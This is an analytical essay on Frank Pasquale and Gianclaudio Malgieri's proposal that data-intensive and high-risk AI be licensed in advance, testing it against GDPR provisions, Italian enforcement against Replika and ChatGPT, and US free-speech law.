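# Frank Pasquale's proposal to license data-intensive and high-risk AI

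## Why Pasquale wants AI checked before it is used

Frank Pasquale is a law professor at Cornell University who writes on the regulation of algorithms and AI. Since 2021 he has argued that companies should need official permission to run large-scale data operations or put high-risk AI on the market, and should get it only by proving that they meet legal standards. He wrote most of the texts making this argument with Gianclaudio Malgieri, a scholar of data protection law at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

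Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if people must satisfy it before an activity begins, as with a driving test. *Ex post* regulation works through investigations, penalties and lawsuits after the activity has begun or caused harm, as with a speeding fine. Licensure is a strict kind of ex ante regulation in which an activity is unlawful until a public authority permits it. Two European laws form the background to the proposal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, governs the processing of personal data and mostly works ex post. The EU AI Act of 2024, still a draft when Pasquale and Malgieri were writing, sets duties according to the risk of an AI system's use.

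The proposal took shape over four texts. In *If You Don't Trust A.I. Yet, You're Not Wrong*, a New York Times essay of 30 July 2021, Pasquale and Malgieri (2021) urged the United States to learn from the draft AI Act. They wanted to ban more uses than the draft did and to have hiring software overseen, but they did not yet ask for licenses. Pasquale, writing alone, proposed licenses in the Knight Institute's *Licensure as Data Governance* on 28 September 2021. That essay covers what he calls data practices, meaning the collection, analysis, transfer and use of data, including inferences drawn from the analysis. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale 2022), a working paper dated 3 May 2022, applied the idea to AI. Under its scheme, a developer would assess its own system and certify the result, and a system found to be high-risk would then need a regulator's approval.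 The fullest version of the proposal is *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale 2023), a journal article published online on 6 November 2023.

Pasquale and Malgieri cite others who proposed licenses before them. In 2012, Saule Omarova called for mandatory approval of complex financial products. Andrew Tutt took the American drug regulator as his model in his 2017 article "An FDA for Algorithms." In 2019, Germany's Data Ethics Commission recommended licensing or preliminary official checks for algorithmic systems with an appreciable potential for harm.

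### Why consent does not protect people

Many privacy laws are based on consent. A person decides who may have her data, and her agreement with the company governs what it may do with that data. Pasquale objects in the Knight Institute essay that companies collect a lot of data without any agreement. Google, for example, did not ask people before driving its camera cars down their streets.

Inference widens the gap, because a company can work out a fact that the person never disclosed and may not know herself. Pasquale's main example is an AI program that used only writing samples to predict, with 75 percent accuracy, who would get Alzheimer's disease. An insurer could use such a tool to refuse someone long-term care cover, and an employer could use it to turn her down for a job, without her ever learning why. Pasquale names no company that has done this, so the example is a forecast of misuse.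 The program's mistakes would also do damage. Suppose one person in ten in some group will develop the disease, and the program is right 75 percent of the time both for those people and for everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 75 correctly and 225 wrongly.

When there is an agreement, users usually have to accept the terms or go without the service, and the company can change the terms later. Germany's competition authority said in 2019 that Facebook users had not consented voluntarily if their only alternative was to leave the network. Poor people have even less choice. For example, some lenders offer credit to people with little borrowing history in return for access to their social media activity.

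People also cannot check afterwards whether companies keep their promises. Europeans may demand to see the data that a company holds on them, but nobody with a job and a family has time to do this with thousands of companies. Malgieri and Pasquale's 2023 article repeats this passage almost word for word, with "AI" in place of "data". The argument is less convincing there because it fits data brokers, whom most people have never heard of, better than hiring software, where an applicant knows which employer rejected her. The article adds two arguments that suit AI better. If every car comes to contain AI, telling buyers so doesn't give them a choice. One person also cannot consent to a risk on another's behalf. A driver might choose an autonomous car that would swerve into a crowd to save him, but the people in the crowd have not agreed to that risk.

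Malgieri and Pasquale would keep notice and consent. They think it vital, for instance, that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. But they argue that consent cannot be the main safeguard, and this is the best supported of their premises.

### Why penalties come too late

Pasquale argues that regulators, like individuals, cannot police companies well because they cannot see enough of what companies do with data. Trade secrecy, nondisclosure agreements and technical complexity hide data practices even from diligent investigators, and there are too few investigators. When regulators do catch a large firm, he writes, the fine is "the economic equivalent of a parking ticket", which the firm treats as a cost of doing business.

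Pasquale offered little evidence for his point about fines in 2021, but a recent case is a better test of it. In November 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Meta €805 million after finding that one tap on an Android phone did not amount to consent. Panetta (2026), in *The Garante's recent 805M euro sanction on the ePrivacy Directive*, calls it the highest fine in the authority's history. Yet it equals about 0.47 percent of Meta's worldwide revenue, according to Teraz.sk's *Taliansky úrad na ochranu údajov udelil firme Meta pokutu 805 miliónov* (2026), a Slovak news report. Rijo (2026), in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*, reports that the legal maximum was €6.84 billion and that Meta can halve the fine by obeying the order.

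These figures suggest that fines are a weak deterrent, but they are not conclusive. A fine deters when its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the firm gains from the violation, and a fine's share of total revenue does not measure that chance or that gain. The discount also gives Meta an incentive of about €400 million to change its conduct, which an ordinary parking ticket does not offer a driver.

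The chance that a company actually pays a fine is probably the weaker part of the system. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), an article on an advertising news site, reports that only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. It also reports that Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines, totalling €47,000. The article cites the advocacy group noyb for the share of Irish fines against major companies that the state had collected, which noyb puts at 0.6 percent. That figure comes from a campaigner, and Ireland may still collect some of the money, since companies were contesting billions in court.

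Even a large and certain fine does not help someone whose loss cannot be repaired. Malgieri and Pasquale write that AI can cause wrongs too serious for later compensation, and they mention, without giving a source, a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged. Pasquale's more detailed argument is about data being used for something other than its original purpose. In the 2000s, Americans heard that if they had an emergency far from home, a doctor could look up their prescriptions in a large database and avoid a dangerous combination of medicines. That use was not quickly profitable and never became widespread, but private insurers found the databases useful for identifying "preexisting conditions" and denying people coverage.

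In a note to the Knight Institute essay, Pasquale accepts that the databases became much less menacing to most consumers after the Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped insurers from turning people away over preexisting conditions. He replies that Congress could repeal the act or a court could strike it down. That is fair, but a legislature could also repeal a licensing law. The act solved most of the problem by banning one use of the data, without requiring a license.

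### The Italian orders against Replika and ChatGPT

The last premise is that a regulator may find an app unlawful only after large numbers of people have come to depend on it, emotionally or for their work. The regulator must then either let the violation continue or hurt users by blocking the app. Malgieri and Pasquale call this a double bind and say it arose twice in Italy in 2023. On 2 February the Garante blocked Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, largely out of concern for children and vulnerable people. On 30 March it blocked ChatGPT, ten days after a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Malgieri and Pasquale think both orders were right, but report that many users suffered emotional distress and similar harm.

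Their evidence for the distress is thin. They cite a Vice article about people whose Replika companions had suddenly stopped engaging in erotic role-play, a product change separate from the Italian block. They cite no evidence of distress among ChatGPT users. The Vice article does support the weaker claim that people grow attached to such systems and can be hurt by an abrupt change.

Both cases went on for years. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali lifted the Replika block on 22 June 2023, on conditions listed in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). They included a clearer privacy policy, an age check at registration, and a waiting period so that a child who had been turned away could not simply type in another birth date. On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined Replika's American owner, Luka, €5 million, and it announced the decision in *AI* (2025) on 19 May. It had found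 that in February 2023 Luka had no age check and had identified no legal basis for its use of personal data. It also found that the newer age check was still deficient in several respects. The announcement carries a note that an appeal was pending.

The Garante suspended its block on ChatGPT after twelve days in return for a list of changes, then fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land, the court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, after which only Ireland could decide the case. The Garante's decision had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch period of generative AI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

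The fines support Pasquale's argument, since the one against OpenAI came nineteen months after the block and did not stand. The blocks support it less well. The Cross-Border Data Forum analysis credits the ChatGPT order with a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, all within weeks. A regulator that acts after release has real power if it can block a service, even if its fines fail. A licensing authority would also face the problems that undid the fine, because companies could challenge its refusals in court and someone would still have to settle which country's authority decides.

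### Whether licensing follows

If consent fails and penalties arrive late, small or not at all, then regulating AI only after the fact protects people badly. This doesn't show that a license is the best remedy, because the same facts support several others.

A legislature could raise fines and hire more investigators. That would address the complaint that violations are cheap, but it would not undo irreparable harm or help users who have come to rely on a product. Mandatory audits would let outsiders examine companies' systems without making companies wait for permission. Liability law can even shift the burden of proof, which is the main advantage claimed for licensing. Malgieri and Pasquale cite with approval a position discussed in the European Parliament that would have presumed the user of an AI system to be at fault unless it showed otherwise. A company that expects to lose in court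 without good records will test its product before launch. However, this works only if victims sue, and someone rejected by an insurer because of a secret Alzheimer's prediction does not know that she has a case.

A ban would stop that insurer, as the Affordable Care Act stopped others. Pasquale favors bans for the worst uses, but he does not want to lose predictions that a doctor could put to good use. Under a licensing system, a regulator could let a clinic use the prediction and refuse an insurer. A ban that applied only to insurers could do the same, provided that lawmakers had thought of insurers in time. Licensing therefore has its clearest advantage where the harm is grave, the victims cannot detect it, and nobody can list the bad uses in advance. Many large-scale data practices do not meet those conditions.

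A licensing agency could also be short of staff. Pasquale opens the Knight essay with regulators who have too much work and too few resources, and the agency would draw on the same pool of people. It would also have to read every application, whereas an investigator can pick the suspicious cases. Malgieri and Pasquale answer that licensing shifts the work to the company. A product is unlawful until its provider proves otherwise, so the agency doesn't have to uncover violations at a secretive firm and can refuse an application that leaves its questions unanswered.

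This deals well with secrecy but only partly with the shortage of staff. The agency still needs people who can tell a sound file from one that merely looks sound, and the company chooses what goes into it. An overstretched agency might hold up harmless products for months, or approve nearly everything. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies and charge fees. They concede that the standard "may not seem administrable now", and they leave estimating its cost to later work.

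They also describe licensing as a complement to ex post law, since a company can win a license with promises and then drop them. Audits, renewals, penalties and lawsuits would all continue. This makes the proposal more sensible but reduces its advantage, because it would still depend on inspectors, and the lack of inspectors was the reason for proposing it. The double bind could also return if a licensed system turned out to be harmful after some years and the agency had to withdraw it from people who relied on it, though an earlier check should make this rarer. The most certain gain is that a product stays off the market while the authority decides whether to license it, whereas Replika and ChatGPT already had users when the Garante began investigating.

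## Justification: what a provider would have to prove

Malgieri and Pasquale argue that a provider applying for a license should justify its system, which means proving to the authority that the system complies with the law. This demands more than an explanation of how the system works, which is what many lawyers and computer scientists want from opaque AI.

### How justification differs from explanation

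An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced a result. It might name the factors that mattered most, or a change that would have led to a different result. Malgieri and Pasquale call explanations descriptive because explanations refer only to the system. A justification needs a norm from outside the system, such as a legal principle, and proof that the system meets it.

Suppose an employer uses software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone below 60. A woman scores 55, and the provider can give her a true and complete explanation: she lost ten points for an eleven-month gap in her CV. She spent those months on maternity leave. If such gaps do not predict how well people do the job, the rule puts women at a disadvantage for no good reason, and EU law treats that as indirect discrimination. The explanation helps her discover the problem, but it does not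 make the rejection lawful.

Malgieri and Pasquale note that with deep learning it may be nearly impossible to find the specific reasons for a single decision. A provider could still run such a system on thousands of applications and show how often it makes mistakes and which applicants it gets wrong.

They still treat transparency as part of justification, because people need to understand a decision to contest it. They cite a 2022 case on airline passenger data, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the EU Court of Justice warned that opaque AI could deprive people of an effective legal remedy. They also want providers to publish the justification, or a summary of it, so that people can use it in complaints and lawsuits.

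The choice of norm matters as much as the proof that a system meets it. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) distinguishes a decision-maker's primary goals from the goals that constrain it, and Malgieri and Pasquale adopt this distinction. An employer's primary goal is to find productive staff, while privacy and equality law limit how it may do so. A provider of hiring software would therefore have to prove both that the software finds productive staff and that it does so within those limits.

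Malgieri and Pasquale also cite research in which justifications changed users' attitudes to a system more than other kinds of explanation did. This supports their case, but it is equally a reason for caution, because false justifications can persuade people too. Someone independent therefore has to check the provider's proof.

### The Article 5 test applied to hiring software

Malgieri and Pasquale use Article 5 of the GDPR as their norm. It lists the principles that all processing of personal data must respect. Malgieri had already proposed this kind of test in *"Just" Algorithms* (2021). The 2023 article applies only one of these principles, data minimization, to hiring, but we can infer what evidence the others would require for the CV software.

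| Principle | What the provider must prove | Evidence for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | The processing has a legal basis, and the GDPR allows any decision made without a human | A legal analysis, and a procedure for rejected applicants to reach a human |
| Fairness | The system respects people's expectations and does not discriminate, manipulate or exploit their weaker position | Rejection and error rates by sex, age, ethnicity and disability, with a reason for each difference |
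| Transparency | People receive meaningful information about the system's logic and consequences | A notice before they apply and, on request, the main factors in their score |
| Purpose limitation | The data and the algorithm serve their original purpose | A record of where the training CVs came from and what their owners agreed to |
| Data minimization | The decision requires every piece of data used | A list of inputs with a reason for each |
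| Accuracy | The data are correct and the algorithm produces accurate results | A comparison of scores with later job performance |
| Storage limitation | The system does not rely on outdated data or algorithms | Deletion dates for old applications and a schedule for retraining |
| Integrity and confidentiality | The system is secure and safe | Reports from outside testers who tried to steal applications or alter scores |
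| Accountability | People can use their rights in practice, and the provider can prove everything above | Records of how the employer answered applicants who contested a score |

Some of this evidence exists only once people have used the software. A new product has no record of contested scores, and nobody yet knows how the people it selects will perform. The provider would need a supervised trial, which Malgieri and Pasquale do not discuss. Even with a trial, an employer would not learn how well the rejected applicants would have done.

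Two of the principles also conflict. Malgieri and Pasquale write that an employer looking for the worthiest candidate does not need to know anyone's religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation or likelihood of taking maternity leave, and so should not collect this information. They hope this will expose employers who hide deliberate discrimination behind data analysis. But a provider without ethnicity data cannot check whether its software rejects one ethnic group more often than another. The provider could keep sensitive data in a separate test set that the scoring software never uses, though the article does not suggest this.

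The Knight Institute essay has a shorter list: security, nondiscrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Security matches integrity and confidentiality, and nondiscrimination is part of fairness. Appropriateness roughly covers lawfulness, purpose limitation and data minimization. Correctability combines the duty to fix errors with the right to contest a decision. Transparency and storage limitation have no counterpart on the short list. The 2023 article repeats that list as the conditions for a license and then builds its test on Article 5, without saying which prevails. This matters because a secret scoring system might meet all five conditions on the short list but fail Article 5's transparency requirement.

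### Whether the GDPR already presumes illegality

The article's most ambitious claim is that algorithmic decisions are illegal by default unless the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process personal data, justifies them. Malgieri and Pasquale base this claim on Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which makes the controller responsible for complying with the other principles and for being able to demonstrate that it does. From this duty they infer a rebuttable presumption that the processing breaks those principles. They cite guidance from the British data protection regulator and an article on the legal website Lexology, but no court ruling.

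A duty to be able to prove something is weaker than a licensing requirement. A taxpayer must keep receipts for the expenses she deducts, and she loses the deduction if she cannot produce them. But the tax office does not presume that her return is false, and she does not need its approval before filing. Similarly, in a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), the Court of Justice held that the agency had to prove in a lawsuit for damages that its security had been appropriate, but that the attack's success did not by itself prove the security inadequate. Under that ruling, the agency loses on this point if it lacks evidence, but nobody has to produce such evidence before they start handling data.

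Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that the GDPR does not require prior authorization for high-risk processing, but they note that some older national laws did. Italy required its regulator's approval for processing sensitive data, and France required authorization for some uses of genetic and biometric data. Malgieri and Pasquale offer these laws as precedents for licensing, and they are good ones. But the laws also show that European lawmakers knew how to require permission in advance, and the GDPR contains no such general rule.

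Other scholars support the duty to justify more clearly than they support the presumption. Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, described a dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation or only a limited right to information. In a 2019 article of the same title, Storm and Moerel argued that controllers owe people information, an explanation and a justification. *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, derives a similar duty from accountability, under which a controller must show that the correlations its algorithm uses are meaningful and unbiased. A controller can have all of these duties even if its system is not presumed illegal at launch.

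Another problem is that Article 5(2) puts the burden of proof on the controller, whereas the license would put it on the provider. With hiring software, the controller is usually the employer, and a provider that only sells the program may never see an application. The paper moves from "data controller" to "AI providers" without explaining how the duty passes between them. Its scope is also inconsistent, since the test covers all AI systems in some places, while the presumption in the conclusion covers only high-risk ones.

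The presumption therefore makes more sense as a proposal for a new law than as a reading of the GDPR. Pasquale presented it that way in 2021, when he wrote that policymakers tend to presume that companies' data practices are legal and asked what would happen if they reversed that presumption.

### Automated decisions and Article 22

The GDPR comes closest to such a presumption in Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that Europe's data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains. They also say that a token human review does not exempt a decision from it.

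In December 2023, a month after Malgieri and Pasquale's article appeared, the Court of Justice widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives the score "draws strongly" on it, so SCHUFA could not avoid Article 22 simply because someone else refused the loan. By the same reasoning, a company that scores job applicants could fall under Article 22 if employers nearly always follow its scores. This would partly close the gap between controllers and providers, at least where the provider runs the scoring itself.

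The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), came in February 2025. As Rijo summarizes it, a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must put that claim to an authority or court instead of refusing to answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

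Pasquale complains that in the United States trade secrecy often stops even diligent people from finding out how a company has used their data. The ruling gives Europeans some protection against that, but they still have to know which company to ask. The ruling also makes it harder for a provider to offer justification in place of explanation. A provider with an inscrutable hiring system could show excellent test results and still be unable to tell an applicant what procedure it had applied to her. But having to explain a decision doesn't mean having to justify it. The woman with the gap in her CV would get a clearer account of the ten-point deduction, but would still have to argue for herself that it was unlawful.

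A recent fine shows that Article 22 has force, but that enforcing it can be slow. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose ratings were low. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority objected that Uber had not properly informed the drivers or provided adequate human review. Those failings are violations even if some of the drivers had committed fraud, which is roughly how a presumption of unlawfulness should work. But the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber said it would appeal.

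Article 22 may soon change. It currently gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, which would instead say that companies may make such decisions under certain conditions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a digital rights group, found that the member states' first draft seemed to drop this change to the article's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, restored the wording about a right but kept one concession to companies, which could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

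The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament settles its position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 applies. Britain has already moved away from it. Since February 2026, British law has permitted significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

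### Fairness, accuracy and general-purpose models

Malgieri and Pasquale concede that neither the GDPR nor official guidance nor case law defines fairness well. This is a serious problem for a test that a company must pass before selling a product, because common measures of fairness can contradict one another.

The hiring software might pass 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified ones in both group A and group B. If 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, the software passes 40 of them and 10 of the others, for a total of 50. If 20 of 100 applicants in group B are qualified, it passes 16 of them and 16 of the others, for a total of 32. The error rates are identical, but group A's pass rate is more than one and a half times group B's.

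Adjusting the software cannot remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people who pass and *f* the share of unqualified people who pass, then the group's pass rate is *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. When *p* differs between groups, equal error rates produce equal pass rates only if *t* equals *f*, and then the software is no better than a lottery. Someone has to decide which measure counts, but Malgieri and Pasquale do not choose one or say who should. If the regulator leaves the choice to the provider, the provider can pick whichever measure its product passes.

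They accept that accurate decisions can perpetuate social injustice. Software might correctly predict which applicants will take the least time off, for example, and so reject people with disabilities. They reply that accuracy is only one of the principles and must be read together with the others. That reply is sound, but it relies more on fairness, the least defined principle on the list.

The article does not address how general-purpose models could satisfy purpose limitation, under which the provider should show that the algorithm was not developed for one purpose and then used for another. A language model that can write poems, fix code and rank CVs fails that requirement almost by definition. The article discusses ChatGPT as a case of late enforcement but does not explain how OpenAI could have justified it beforehand.

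A regulator could license each use separately, so that a company selling a CV screener built on such a model would have to justify the screener. The company could test the screener for discrimination and accuracy, but it probably could not say whose data the underlying model was trained on or why the data were first collected. Only the model's developer could supply that part of the proof, and the developer would not be applying for the license.

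## What a license would allow, and whether free-speech law permits it

Neither of Pasquale's two main texts contains a draft statute, but a reader can piece together the terms of the license from both. A company would apply to a public authority, and submit its justification, before starting a new data practice or selling a new AI system. Outside bodies might test the system, for example to confirm that it ignores religion or ethnic origin. If satisfied, the authority would permit the system for a stated purpose, and other uses would stay unlawful.

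Malgieri and Pasquale suggest that the authority could audit license holders and make them renew their licenses. They compare renewal to the rules for driver's licenses, which older people must renew so that officials can check their sight and hearing. They do not say how long a license would last or whether the authority could withdraw one early. Without that power, an authority that discovered a serious fault would have to wait for the renewal date or go to court.

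Both texts would also let lawmakers treat existing practices as licensed. This would make a law easier to pass, but it would spare the stores of data that Pasquale complains about. New companies would also need permission that their established rivals never had to seek.

### Detecting Parkinson's disease from mouse movements

The main attraction of a license is that it could allow good uses of a prediction while forbidding bad ones. Malgieri and Pasquale's chief example comes from *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018), which tested whether a search engine could detect Parkinson's disease from the way people used it. The researchers took American logs from Microsoft's Bing for the 18 months ending in February 2017, with users' identities removed. The logs covered 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of the disease.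 The researchers counted 703 of these people as patients because they had also typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons".

The researchers then trained a program to tell the 703 from everyone else. It used their searches, their probable age and sex, and their mouse movements, including small oscillations that suggest a tremor. Given one patient and one other user chosen at random, the program scored the patient higher 94 percent of the time. With six months of logs instead of 18, that figure fell to 82 percent.

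The program caught 34.6 percent of the patients at a setting that flagged only 0.1 percent of the other users. That meant flagging about 243 patients and 31,300 other people. Some of those others probably had the disease but never mentioned a diagnosis in a Bing search. No doctor examined anyone for the study, so the true error rate is unknown.

Malgieri and Pasquale make the study sound more predictive than it was. They write that the researchers analyzed mouse movements from six months before people searched for the disease. White and colleagues actually averaged each person's movements over the whole period of the logs, and they thought the program was probably detecting existing disease, not forecasting it. The program also gave more weight to how often, and how soon, people repeated a search than it gave to tremor. This weighting helps the case for licensing, because a license can cover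 the inference itself, whatever data it comes from. A law that protected only mouse movements, scrolling and clicks would cover most of the program's signals but miss the two strongest.

Under the proposal, an insurer or employer probably could not lawfully calculate anyone's risk of Parkinson's, because it could not show a health reason for doing so. A health care provider could get a license to offer early diagnosis and support, and researchers could still publish general findings. The program's false alarms justify treating these users differently. A clinic can examine the people the program flags, so a false alarm means some worry and an appointment. An insurer that refused them all would turn away thousands of healthy people without telling them why.

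The example is more complicated in practice, because Microsoft has the logs and the clinic does not. Microsoft would either need a license to hand over its users' records or have to run the program itself and approach people about their health. Malgieri and Pasquale do not say which they would allow. In *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection*, Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues (2019) studied a short online mouse test, which 46 people with parkinsonism completed. A test like that may be a simpler option, because the patient knows what it is for and her clinic does not need her search history.

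### Facial recognition

Some ethicists want to ban facial recognition altogether, but Malgieri and Pasquale would license a few valuable uses and forbid the rest. They think it may be reasonable to build a specialized database of terrorists' faces, or to use the technology to spot clusters of infection early. Using it to ticket speeders or catch benefit cheats, they say, would be "like using a sledgehammer to kill a fly", and a rational government would refuse to license it for those purposes.

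Under the principle of proportionality, a more intrusive tool needs a more important purpose. This does not settle the cases between finding a terrorist and finding a speeding driver, such as a search for a missing child or a suspected burglar, though most people would accept the principle itself. Police could also use the same software for all of these searches. Licensing the provider would therefore do little unless the license also bound the police force that bought the software, but the proposal puts the burden of proof mainly on providers.

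### Sherrod Brown's draft bill

Pasquale took a list of permitted purposes from the draft Data Accountability and Transparency Act, which Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, released on 18 June 2020. As quoted in Pasquale's Knight Institute essay, the draft barred a company from collecting, using or sharing personal data unless it could "demonstrate" that the data were "strictly necessary" for a purpose named in the act. One such purpose was public-interest research that could not be done with anonymized data. The draft also barred discrimination in housing, employment, credit and insurance, and its protected characteristics included biometric information, which Pasquale thinks would cover hand movements.

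Brown's draft reversed the presumption of legality without creating a license. A company would have needed a permitted purpose and had to prove necessity, but would not have had to wait for approval. According to the Senate Banking Committee's press release *Brown Releases New Proposal That Would Protect Consumers' Privacy from Bad Actors* (2020), chief executives would have certified compliance, and a new agency would have enforced the act. In the same release, Pasquale called the bill "the gold standard for privacy reform". A year later, he suggested that a stricter version might require data brokers to get a license.

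Brown's draft is a poor fit for Pasquale's facial recognition example. It would have banned the technology outright, so a government that followed it could not license the terrorist database.

Kirk Herath, a former chief privacy officer at a large insurer, attacked Brown's draft from the other side. In *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2021), he pointed out that American privacy law, even in California, relies more or less on consent, and that Brown would replace that whole system. Pasquale wants a change of roughly that size.

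Brown said he would introduce the bill, according to EPIC's *Senator Brown Unveils Data Accountability and Transparency Act* (2020), but he appears never to have done so. The Washington Examiner's *Ohio senator wants to shake up privacy regulations* gave the bill little chance in an election year. In June 2021 he instead cosponsored Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Data Protection Act. The Senate Banking Committee's *Gillibrand Introduces New and Improved Consumer Watchdog Agency* (2021) describes an agency that would make rules, investigate and fine, but doesn't mention permits. That bill never left committee. Brown lost his seat in 2024 but won a special election on 3 November 2026, according to Stevenson's *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances* (2026), so he will have another chance to introduce his own bill.

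### What the texts leave unsettled

The proposal does not make clear whether a company would always need permission. In some passages the company must "certify" that it meets the standards, and in others it must apply and wait. A company that certifies its own product can start selling it the same day, and the authority finds out about a false certificate only by investigating, which is how ex post regulation already works. The 2022 working paper's two-step scheme, which requires approval only for high-risk systems, is the most workable way to combine the two, but the 2023 article does not clearly adopt it.

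The article is inconsistent about whether the license would cover only high-risk AI or all AI, and the choice determines whether it would reach Malgieri and Pasquale's own examples. They say that they take their definition of high-risk AI from the draft EU AI Act, but they also complain that the draft treated chatbots as only a limited risk. If the license covered only high-risk AI under that definition, Replika and ChatGPT would not have needed one as ordinary chatbots, and the Italian double bind would have arisen anyway. If it covered all AI, the authority would have to approve spam filters and chess programs. The obvious fix is to add companion chatbots and similar products to the high-risk list.

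The suggested threshold has a related fault. In 2021 Pasquale proposed that a company holding sensitive data on more than one million people should have to prove its security was sound before collecting more. That makes sense, because the company can stop collecting during the review. The 2023 article applies the same number to AI systems that already affect more than a million people. By then the product has been on sale for some time, and refusing a license would take it away from a million users. An authority could avoid this by first licensing a product for a limited number of users, then requiring a fuller justification before it grew.

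A threshold based on size also misses small companies with dangerous products. Malgieri and Pasquale concede this and give the example of a start-up that scores students. They say small firms should face a "nuanced" regime rather than be exempt, but they don't describe that regime. The thresholds they cite from other laws range from about 500 leaked records to 45 million platform users, so they offer little guidance.

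The largest gap in both texts is that they don't specify when the authority must refuse a license, leaving the grounds for denial to future work. In the United States, that omission could be enough for a court to strike down the law.

### The argument that data is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts apply it to companies as well as people. Malgieri and Pasquale write mainly about Europe, where they expect free-speech claims against licensing to be much weaker. But Pasquale addressed his 2021 proposal to Americans, and he devoted a section of the essay to this objection.

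The legal scholar Jane Bambauer (2014) made this argument most fully in *Is data speech?*, where she claimed that the First Amendment protects the creation of knowledge as well as its expression. When it is unclear whether something counts as speech, she would have courts look at the government's motive. She argued that lawmakers worry about data because people can learn from it, so privacy laws "regulate minds, not technology". Pasquale knows the argument well, having been the discussant when Bambauer presented the paper in 2013. In *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3*, Tushnet (2013) noted a comment that the paper set the agenda for conflicts between privacy and free speech.

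Her argument applies to the Parkinson's example, because an authority that forbids an insurer to calculate the risk does so to stop the insurer from learning it. The Knight essay's scheme would also require anyone who analyzes data on a large scale to get permission. That could include the researchers, who analyzed the behavior of 31 million people. An official could have turned them down before anyone knew what the data would show.

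The Supreme Court moved partway toward Bambauer's position in *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011). Vermont pharmacies were selling records of which doctors prescribed which drugs. Data companies turned the records into reports that drug manufacturers' sales representatives used to tailor their pitches. A Vermont law restricted the sale and use of the records for marketing, and six justices voted to strike it down. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Sorrell v. IMS Health*.

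The Court did not need to go that far to decide the case. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the Court struck down the law because it burdened speech based on its content and the speaker's identity. The law stopped drug marketers from using the records but let others use them. This reasoning is awkward for Pasquale, because a license that let a clinic draw an inference but forbade an insurer to draw the same one would also depend on who was drawing it and why.

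*Sorrell* threatens the proposal, but two points leave open whether the proposal is constitutional. First, Vermont was trying to make salespeople less persuasive, whereas an insurer that refuses someone cover is not trying to persuade anybody. Second, the Court suggested that Vermont might have had a stronger case with a broader law that allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, as federal medical privacy law does. Brown drafted something close to this, a general ban with narrow exceptions.

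### The parade-permit analogy

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before they speak. Pasquale replies that courts let cities require parade permits to keep streets safe and orderly. If a data license resembled a parade permit, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

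But courts accept parade permits only under strict conditions. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court considered an ordinance that let city officials refuse a march if "public welfare", "decency" or "good order" required it. The Court held that a permit law needs narrow, objective and definite standards. Pasquale's list of conditions for a license includes "appropriateness", which is at least as vague as "good order". An official who disliked a company's research could call it inappropriate and refuse the license without giving a more precise reason.

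Better drafting could fix the vagueness. In 2002 the Court upheld Chicago's permit rules for large events in parks, which listed the grounds for refusal, set a deadline of a few weeks and required written reasons. A licensing law could do the same. It could, for instance, require the authority to refuse a license to an insurer that uses health predictions to set prices.

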